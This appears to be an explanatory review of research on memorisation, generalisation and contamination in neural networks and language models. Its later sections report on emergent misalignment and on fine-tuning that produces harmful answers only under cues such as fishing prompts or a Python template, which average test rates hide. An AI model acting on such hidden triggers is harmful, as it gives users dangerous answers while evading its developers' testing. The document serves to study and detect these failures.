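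Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models. Their statistical model gives each template its own level of difficulty, so it uses the pairing between originals and variants. They found a significant drop in eight models. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one.

The variants also contain larger numbers. In one template, the original question has 62 toys in total, including 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and asks for the number of bouncy balls. The template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and requires an answer between 85 and 200, so it can't even produce the original question. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question:

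γ = sum of log₁₀(n)

The original toy question has a γ of 5.1. A variant with 300 toys, including 60 blocks, 50 animals and 40 rings, has a γ of 7.6. The drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models after adjusting for γ.

A post in ICLR Blogposts estimated the effect of this template's larger numbers from how often two models got simple additions wrong. Phi-3.5-mini should get all three operations right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original, compared with 82.1% with the template's larger numbers. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across all templates. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points. One template can't represent all 100, but it shows how arithmetic errors could be mistaken for a failure of reasoning.

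Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt. In one format, the model wrote a short Python program and an interpreter did the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop persisted when the researchers only reworded the examples but disappeared when it wrote programs, which suggests that it could set up the problems but not calculate with larger numbers. Five of the eight models showed no significant drop in any alternative format. Only Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral left the researchers with no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

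These results weaken the original conclusion but don't show that familiarity had no effect. With only 100 originals, a test can easily miss a drop of several points. Larger numbers are also further from the training data, so some of the difference that γ removes may be a real limit of the skill. Where that limit lies matters more to a user than whether to call it a limit of reasoning or of arithmetic.

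Models from 2025 still vary in how well they handle rewording that keeps a problem's numbers the same. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reworded mathematics problems and compared accuracy before and after. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 96%, while Qwen3-32B fell from 89.2% to 84.8% and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B from 83.0% to 76.9%. Some models did slightly better on the reworded problems. High accuracy on the original problems therefore doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on reworded ones, although the differences are mostly small.

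### Irrelevant statements

The last column of the GSM-Symbolic results is harder to explain by chance, because all 25 models did significantly worse. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

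The models may have learned that every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, which is a brittle feature of such problems. They may instead have tried to make sense of an odd question. If someone mentions that five kiwis were small, a helpful reader might assume that those five should be left out of the total.

The forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a test of the second explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't release their questions with irrelevant statements, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added statement was truly irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. One statement that passed was "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls", which doesn't change any count. One that failed was that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which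 could well change the total.

On the unfiltered questions, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. On the 117 filtered questions, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero. The rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current when GSM-Symbolic came out, so progress since 2024 can't explain its smaller drop on the filtered questions. Ambiguous questions may therefore explain much of its original drop.

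The rerun could miss a real drop of 3 or 4 points, because with 117 questions and an accuracy of 95% the standard error is 2 points. The two models used as judges also disagreed often, with Claude Opus keeping 36% of the statements and GPT-5.5 keeping 12%. The drops were still indistinguishable from zero with either selection. A strict filter may also remove the most tempting distractions along with the ambiguous ones.

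Ambiguous wording doesn't explain every mistake in the original study. One question gave the current prices of school supplies, mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and asked how much Liam should pay now. o1-preview wrongly took 10% off the current prices. A later test like the one in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* would need people to answer the same questions, so that the share who misread them could serve as a baseline.

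### New rules

Changing a task's rules takes a model further from its training examples than changing the numbers. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave language models familiar tasks under unfamiliar conditions, such as addition in base 9. In base 9, 25 + 36 is 62, because the ones column adds up to eleven, which is one nine and two left over. A model that has learned the general method for carrying digits can apply it in any base, but one that has learned only base-10 sums will tend to answer 61.

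The models usually did better than chance under the new rules but much worse than under the normal ones, which suggests that part of each skill was general and part was specific to the familiar version. People who fully understand base 9 also add more slowly and less accurately in it than in base 10, so the gap measures practice as well as memorisation. The models in the study, such as GPT-4, are several generations old, so the size of their gaps is only of historical interest.

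A model can memorise its training examples and learn a rule at the same time. Xie and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who from what the islanders say about each other. After further training on such puzzles, models solved nearly all the training puzzles but often failed when the researchers changed one small detail. The same training also made the models better at entirely new puzzles.

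Xie and colleagues score memorisation by multiplying accuracy on the originals by the share of solved originals that the model fails once they are altered. In the earlier example with 500 questions, accuracy is 0.90 and the model fails 75 of the 450 altered questions, so the score is

0.90 × 75 / 450 = 0.15

This is the share of all questions that the model solves only in their original form. It leaves out the 15 questions that the model solves only in their altered form, and it doesn't adjust for any difference in difficulty between the two forms, so it needs a comparison model as much as the plain gap does.

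A model can therefore fail on puzzles that closely resemble its training examples and still have learned a skill that works on less similar ones. A high memorisation score on the training puzzles doesn't imply low accuracy on new ones, so a tester has to measure both.

### A cliff or a slope?

The shape of the accuracy curve may be more informative than the total drop. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a memorised answer fails suddenly as the prompt changes, while a general skill declines gradually. They altered each prompt at five increasing levels and defined its sensitivity as the largest drop between one level and the next.

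| Level of change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Slope | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Both of these invented curves fall by 0.70 in total, but only the first has a sharp edge.

The study used 19 benchmarks to test eight open models for writing and analysing code. Another model reworded the prompts that were in English. In prompts that were in code, the researchers gave random names to more and more of the variables, which doesn't change what a program does. They collected three answers at each level of change to reduce the effect of chance.

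Most models scored below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks. StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems that Djiré and colleagues list among StarCoder's training data. One would expect this if the measure detects memorisation. But they also list CodeContest among StarCoder's training data, and its score on that benchmark didn't stand out in the same way, so exposure alone evidently doesn't produce a high score.

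Sensitivity was surprisingly low on two benchmarks that researchers had suspected of leaking into training data. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, it was 0.2–0.4, compared with 0.5–0.8 on other bug-repair tests. On CVEFixes, which contains security flaws and their corrections, it was below 0.1 for every model. The models may have learned general patterns of bugs and flaws. Alternatively, Djiré and colleagues suggest, a model that has seen many copies of an example may learn to tolerate small changes to it. The model would then reproduce the memorised answer for a wider range of inputs and fail only when the changes were larger than those tested.

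A sensitivity score of zero can also mean that the model got the original and every variant wrong, so its performance had no room to drop. A high score may mean that the model never had enough relevant training to cope with the variants. The scores are best read together with plain accuracy.

The hypothesis is also uncertain. Djiré and colleagues illustrate it with GPT-4o, whose completion of a Shakespeare poem collapsed after small changes to the prompt, while its completion of a recent BBC text got worse gradually. But in Stoehr and colleagues' test, small changes to the prefix disrupted memorised paragraphs less, on average, than other paragraphs. A sudden drop in performance is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish memorisation.

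### Leaked test questions

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. To measure its effect directly, researchers can leak the questions themselves. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, added 50 questions and answers from each of five benchmarks to the training data of small and medium-sized models and held back 950 others. They also varied how strongly training pushed the models to memorise, using the loss

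(1 − α) × ordinary cross-entropy + α × sharpened cross-entropy

The sharpened version divides the logits by 0.1 before converting them to probabilities. This makes the differences between logits ten times larger, so training rewards the model for putting the right token clearly ahead of the others. At α = 0, training is normal.

Accuracy on the leaked questions rose with α, while accuracy on the other questions stayed about the same. In GPT-2 Small, raising α from 0 to 1 increased accuracy on leaked questions by roughly 6 to 20 points, depending on the benchmark. These figures are imprecise because each benchmark had only 50 questions, but accuracy on leaked questions rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

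The experiment also shows how an overall score can hide contamination. If 5% of a benchmark has leaked and accuracy on those questions rises by 20 points, the overall score rises by only 1 point. To detect the leak, a developer has to know which questions leaked and score them separately. Finding a few leaked questions also doesn't mean that the whole score is invalid.

Contamination affects current models too. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects, and developers used it for years to compare coding ability. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of its problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions. Seeing the problems in training raises a model's score and flawed tests lower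 it, so the score may overstate or understate the model's coding ability.

If a model correctly proves a result that nobody had proved before, the proof can't have been in its training data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses unsolved problems in its FrontierMath Erdős set of September 2026.

A solution to an open problem may still combine published methods that the model has memorised, as a human mathematician's often does. Somebody also has to check that no overlooked paper already contains the solution. Open problems are a poor way to find where a skill stops working, because nobody knows in advance how difficult they are, and a failure may just mean that the problem is too hard for anyone. One success proves that a model can go beyond its training examples at least once, but a series of graded variants can show how reliably it does so.

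### Computing the boundary exactly

Testing variants only samples the boundary. For some small networks, a program can calculate the boundary exactly, because a ReLU network is built from linear pieces. Each neuron either outputs zero (it is off) or passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, so the whole network is a linear function as long as no neuron switches on or off.

Suppose a classifier judges mangoes by colour c alone, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls a mango good when this score is above zero:

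score = c − 0.4 − 4 × ReLU(c − 0.7)

Up to c = 0.7, the last term is zero, so the score is c − 0.4 and becomes positive at c = 0.4. Above 0.7, the score is 2.4 − 3c, which becomes negative at c = 0.8. The classifier therefore accepts exactly the mangoes with c between 0.4 and 0.8. Solving one equation per piece gives the whole boundary, including the edges of any narrow range that a tester trying a few mangoes could miss.

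Humayun and colleagues (2023) developed *SplineCam*, which finds a deep network's boundary between classes on a two-dimensional slice of the input space, such as the flat surface that passes through three chosen pictures. It finds the lines along which neurons switch on or off, uses them to divide the slice into pieces, and solves for the boundary within each piece.

The restriction to two dimensions is a matter of counting. In a plane, the 100 neurons of a single layer switch along 100 straight lines, which divide it into at most

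1 + 100 + (100 × 99) / 2 = 5,051 pieces

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input numbers, so each of the 100 neurons can be on or off independently of the others, giving up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) pieces. Further layers divide these pieces again. No computer can list them all, so exact maps of the full input space are possible only for networks with few neurons or few inputs.

An exact map of a slice through a memorised picture could show whether the picture sits on a small island, but it can't rule out islands outside that slice. The method doesn't carry over directly to language models, because attention layers aren't made of linear pieces and a prompt is a sequence of separate tokens, so most points between two prompts don't correspond to any text.

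## How far can behaviour be trusted outside the training distribution?

Nobody can map the boundaries of a large language model exactly, so developers have to use its behaviour on the inputs they have tested to judge how it will behave on others. Unless the text mentions weights or activations, "region" in this section means a region of inputs, and "fragile" means easily disrupted by changes to the input.

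Memorisation alone does not show whether a model will fail on new inputs. If a model answers a question from memory, its success is not evidence that it can answer similar questions. But it may also have learned the rule, like the arithmetic networks whose memorised wrong labels hid a nearly perfect method of addition. A model that has memorised nothing can still fail on new inputs because it relies on a brittle feature.

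### What a test score covers

A test score comes with a guarantee, but only for inputs from the same population. If a tester draws n examples at random from the training distribution, and nobody has used them to train or choose the model, then with 95% confidence

true error ≤ test error + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 examples and a test error of 5%, the true error is at most about 6.2%.

When the population changes, which researchers call distribution shift, the general guarantee is much weaker:

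new error ≤ r × old error

Here r is the largest factor by which any kind of input has become more common. If cows on beaches make up 2% of the old pictures and 50% of the new ones, r is 25. An old error of 5% then gives a limit of 125%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The classifier could get every cow on a beach wrong and still have an old error of 5%. For a kind of input that never occurred before, r is infinite.

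*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses coloured pictures of handwritten digits to illustrate the problem. In two groups, the colour usually indicates the right label, and in a third it usually indicates the wrong one. The standard training methods did well on the first two groups and badly on the third. Adding another group in which the colour was usually right left a wide gap between typical and worst-case accuracy, while adding one in which it was usually wrong made the gap much smaller. More varied training data therefore help most when they include the kind of change that will occur when the model is used.

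### When separately trained networks disagree

A developer without labels for the new inputs can train several networks and compare their answers. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested what such a comparison shows when networks have only memorised. They trained 20 small image networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, 20 with random labels, and 20 on pictures of pure noise. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

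The measure of disagreement uses entropy, H, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it is certain:

disagreement = H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of each network's H

If two networks both give "frog" and "ship" 50% each, the disagreement is zero because their predictions are identical. If one gives "frog" 90% and the other gives "ship" 90%, the average is again 50% each, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits.

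The networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either training or test pictures. Those trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training pictures, but on test pictures they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on, while their accuracy stayed near chance. The networks trained on noise disagreed about new noise pictures nearly as much as if each had picked a class at random.

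The training labels specify what a network must answer on the training pictures. If the data contain a pattern that the networks learn, that pattern also determines most of their answers on new pictures. Otherwise, those answers depend on each network's starting weights. This dependence is evidence against the idea that memorising networks simply copy the label of the nearest training picture by some shared measure of similarity, because they would then agree on new pictures too. But the experiment used small networks and deliberately meaningless data, so it doesn't show how much language models disagree about facts they have memorised.

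The disagreement rate between separately trained networks equals their error rate when the networks are calibrated, meaning that the share of networks choosing a class matches how often that class is correct. Suppose 80% of networks call a picture a frog and 20% call it a ship. Two networks picked at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If 80% of pictures with this split are frogs and 20% are ships, a single network is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so disagreement and error are both 0.32. Attri and Guth cite a 2022 study by Jiang and colleagues in which disagreement closely tracked error on new examples.

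Agreement among networks is much weaker evidence. If they have all learned to recognise camels by the sand, they will all call a cow on a beach a camel. Networks can also agree because they share a design. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) trained a group of ReLU networks to predict a quantity that falls with the square of the distance from a centre, then tested them at distances outside the training range. A ReLU network continues in a straight line beyond its last bend, so all the networks went wrong in the same direction. Their disagreement was only about a tenth of their error, a failure the paper calls "consensus without competence".

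Building in part of the rule helped only with that part. A second group of networks calculated the distance exactly and had to learn only how the quantity depends on it. Their error stayed at about 0.05 at new angles but was 4.88 at new distances, twice that of the ordinary networks. Someone who knew which part of the calculation was exact could predict this boundary, but no one could find it by comparing the networks' answers.

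### Predicting accuracy under shift

Although no general guarantee holds under distribution shift, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data are often correlated. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many image models on satellite images, wildlife photographs, and variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data, usually in a close linear relationship. This relationship held across network designs, training settings, dataset sizes and training lengths.

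The correlation can be high even when the drop in performance is large, since all the models could lose 20 points under a shift and still lie exactly on a line. To find the line, a tester also needs labels for the new inputs, which are often unavailable.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) replaces the missing labels with agreement between pairs of models, which often follows nearly the same line as accuracy. In a simplified example, one pair of models agrees on 90% of old inputs and 70% of new ones, and another pair on 80% and 55%. The line through these points is

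new = 1.5 × old − 65

with both values in percent. A model with 88% accuracy on old inputs should then have about 67% on new ones. The tester has used labels only for the old data.

*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting performance on shifted data, found that ranking models by agreement closely matched ranking them by accuracy on two datasets. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.926 on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and 0.979 on microscope pictures of cells. The models were poorly calibrated on both datasets, and more so on the cells, despite the better ranking there. Agreement can therefore be useful even when models are not calibrated well enough for it to equal their accuracy. A correct ranking helps someone choose between models, but deciding whether to use any of them requires knowing their actual error rates.

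Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar data was less strongly correlated with accuracy on shifted data for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for a dataset of tissue samples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correlation can also reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data. Wrong training labels combined with many nuisance features (inputs irrelevant to the answer) are enough to cause this reversal.

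Memorisation is a plausible explanation. A network can use nuisance features to fit wrong labels, as Bayat and colleagues' networks used incidental pixels to fit exceptions. The effects of these features on a new input mostly cancel out while the features vary as they did in training, but they can add up and change the answer if a shift moves many of the features together. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of a linear classifier under such conditions. A tester who relies on the line therefore needs at least a few labelled examples from the new population to check it.

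### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to let the model answer familiar inputs and pass the rest to a person. The simplest way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to treat low confidence as a warning. This can fail, as it did with Attri and Guth's networks trained on random labels, which became confident about test pictures while guessing at chance level. ReLU networks can fail more systematically far from the training data. If the gap between the two highest logits grows in proportion to distance, a gap of 2 becomes 20 at ten times the distance, and the probability of the top answer rises from 0.88 to almost exactly 1.

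A detector can instead measure how far an input's activations are from those of the training examples, but the result then depends on what the network represents. A network that relies mainly on backgrounds may give an image of a cow on a beach nearly the same activations as a training image of a camel on sand, so the detector can miss an input the network gets wrong.

A third kind of detector estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution and flags improbable ones. But the most probable single input can be one that almost never occurs. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 1,000 times, the sequence of all heads has a probability of about 2⁻⁷³⁷, while any particular sequence with 600 heads has a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁷¹. The detector would therefore not flag the all-heads sequence. In the same way, it may assign a blank picture a higher probability than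 any real photograph.

Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs can produce mostly false alarms when such inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 unfamiliar and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting errors, since a model with a systematic method of addition can handle numbers it has never seen, and a model can make mistakes on very common kinds of question.

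### When the general solution is the unwanted one

A model can be untrustworthy outside its training distribution because it fails to generalise, but also because it generalises something nobody wanted it to learn. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset) to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

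Two solutions fit the insecure-code data. The narrow one is to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, and the general one is to behave badly in many situations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two by efficiency and stability and found the general one much easier to reach. An efficient solution fits the data with a smaller norm, as in the competition between circuits during grokking. A stable one keeps working when the weights are perturbed. The general solution was better by these standards, although the developers would not have wanted it.

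Behaviour that generalises robustly may therefore still be unsafe. Rounding the weights, adding noise to them or removing low-curvature directions can show which behaviour survives these changes, but not whether that behaviour is desirable. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) makes a similar point about shortcuts, using a linear model with one reliable feature and one misleading cue. The model's squared-error loss has the same curvature at every setting of the weights, so flatness can't distinguish a solution that uses the cue from one that uses the reliable feature. The paper proposes also checking whether data from different sources push the weights in the same direction.

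Changing the training schedule doesn't easily lead to the narrow solution either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, raising and lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) in several patterns. They looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. Such differences shrank as they evaluated the runs on more questions. They varied only the schedule, so another training method might still find a narrow solution.

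### How general is the misconduct?

The general solution still depends on the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code or harmful advice, then gave them 822 ordinary user prompts that could be answered harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was only −0.07 in the original models.

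The correlation for single prompts is probably weaker, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer that gave the best result. But their experiments on format also show that the training data matter, since examples written as requests for advice produced significantly more misalignment than the same content written as code to complete.

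Researchers disagree about whether one mechanism causes all this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before fine-tuning and were shared across four unrelated subjects. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. Removing them from the weight gradients instead had almost no effect.

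Li and colleagues argue against a single general direction. In one model, the directions they extracted after training on medical and on financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it behave worse. The two studies extracted their directions at different stages and in different ways, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

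The effect is also less widespread than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had nearly learned the coding task. In five of the seven training runs with misalignment, stopping early prevented any detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This late appearance resembles grokking, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

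Tests can miss problems in a model whose training was stopped early, and continued training may undo other protections. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restricted changes to internal features associated with misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued.

Apparent cures for misalignment can also depend on superficial properties of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a 14-billion-parameter model with risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the effect, and the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, a second round could misalign the model again.

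### Misconduct that an average hides

A model can also behave well on every standard question but badly when a prompt resembles part of its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They asked it pairs of questions, one that referred to the sea and one that didn't. In a second experiment, the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers, and they tested the model with and without an instruction to answer in a Python template.

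| GPT-4o fine-tuned on | Question or cue | Harmful answers without the cue | Harmful answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | Bored on a road trip / fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | Making quick money / in the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| 20% insecure code | Python template | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code | Python template | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

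Further training on as many as 10,000 helpful answers didn't fully remove the effect. Even the security-course version of the data, which had seemed harmless, produced misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the prompts contained cues from that course. The helpful data confined the misconduct to fewer inputs, which reduced harm but also made the misconduct harder to find.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 8.7% of prompts about fishing and to no others, and one prompt in 1,000 is about fishing. The overall rate of harmful answers is then about one in 11,500. A tester who tries 1,000 random prompts has an 8% chance of seeing any, while a service that handles a million prompts a day would produce about 87 daily.

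A single overall rate also doesn't always show what kind of harm a model does. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and dangerous instructions, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate could have very different rates of each kind, so two models that look equally safe on average may need different precautions.

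### Can anyone bound what a description leaves out?

Testing more prompts makes a rare failure easier to find but can't rule it out. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes tackling this problem by studying the model's internals. The approach borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods in physics for describing a system at a chosen level of detail. An engineer can design a bridge without tracking its atoms because their individual movements barely affect whether it stands. Greenspan and colleagues similarly want to describe neural networks without the fine detail, and to put a limit on how much the omitted detail could matter.

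Such a description would start from a set of features, such as directions in a model's activations, ordered from coarse to fine. It would also need an observable, which is a measurable behaviour such as the rate of harmful answers, and an error budget ε. The method would keep the features that matter for the observable and discard the rest. It would then guarantee that no change confined to the discarded features can alter the observable by more than ε.

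This is a proposal, and nobody has yet produced such a guarantee for a large language model. It would need several conditions to hold:

- The observable has to cover the behaviour that matters. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit spared logical reasoning but damaged arithmetic, so the directions it removed were negligible for one observable and important for another.
- The ordering from coarse to fine has to match how the model organises information. Physicists can often use distance or energy, but neural networks have no equally obvious scale.
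- The scales have to separate. Once the coarse features are known, the fine details must have little further effect on the observable.
- For a worst-case guarantee, the limit has to hold for every input and every change that the guarantee covers, which is much harder than showing that it holds on average.

The last condition is hard to meet because small effects can add up. Suppose a description leaves out 10,000 details, each of which can move a score by 0.001 in either direction. If they vary independently, their combined effect is typically about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. If they all push the same way, it is 10. An error budget of 0.5 is more than enough for ordinary inputs but far too small for the worst case. The rounding errors that destroyed models' ability to copy repeated sequences reinforced each other in this way.

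A rare mechanism can also look less important than a harmless one. Suppose one feature moves the score by 5 on one input in a million, and another moves it by 0.01 on every input. Their average squared effects are 0.000025 and 0.0001, so in a ranking by this average, the first feature would be discarded before the second. A fishing trigger might rank low for the same reason. Low average curvature can likewise show that few inputs depend on a direction, but it doesn't show that those inputs are unimportant.

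Physicists call a detail dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks as the description becomes coarser but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues list such details among the things that could make their approach fail. They expect rigorous results first in toy models. They accept that guarantees may weaken in realistic systems and that the methods may require too many resources to use on the largest ones. They think a probabilistic limit on the influence of fine detail is reasonably achievable, but regard a strict limit on all of it as an ideal.

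A probabilistic limit could still help if it covered the inputs a model will receive. It would offer less protection against an attacker, who can search for a one-in-a-million prompt and use it every time. Until stronger guarantees exist, developers can look for triggers by building test prompts from unusual parts of the training data, as Dubiński and colleagues did with fish. However, they will find only the triggers they think to test.
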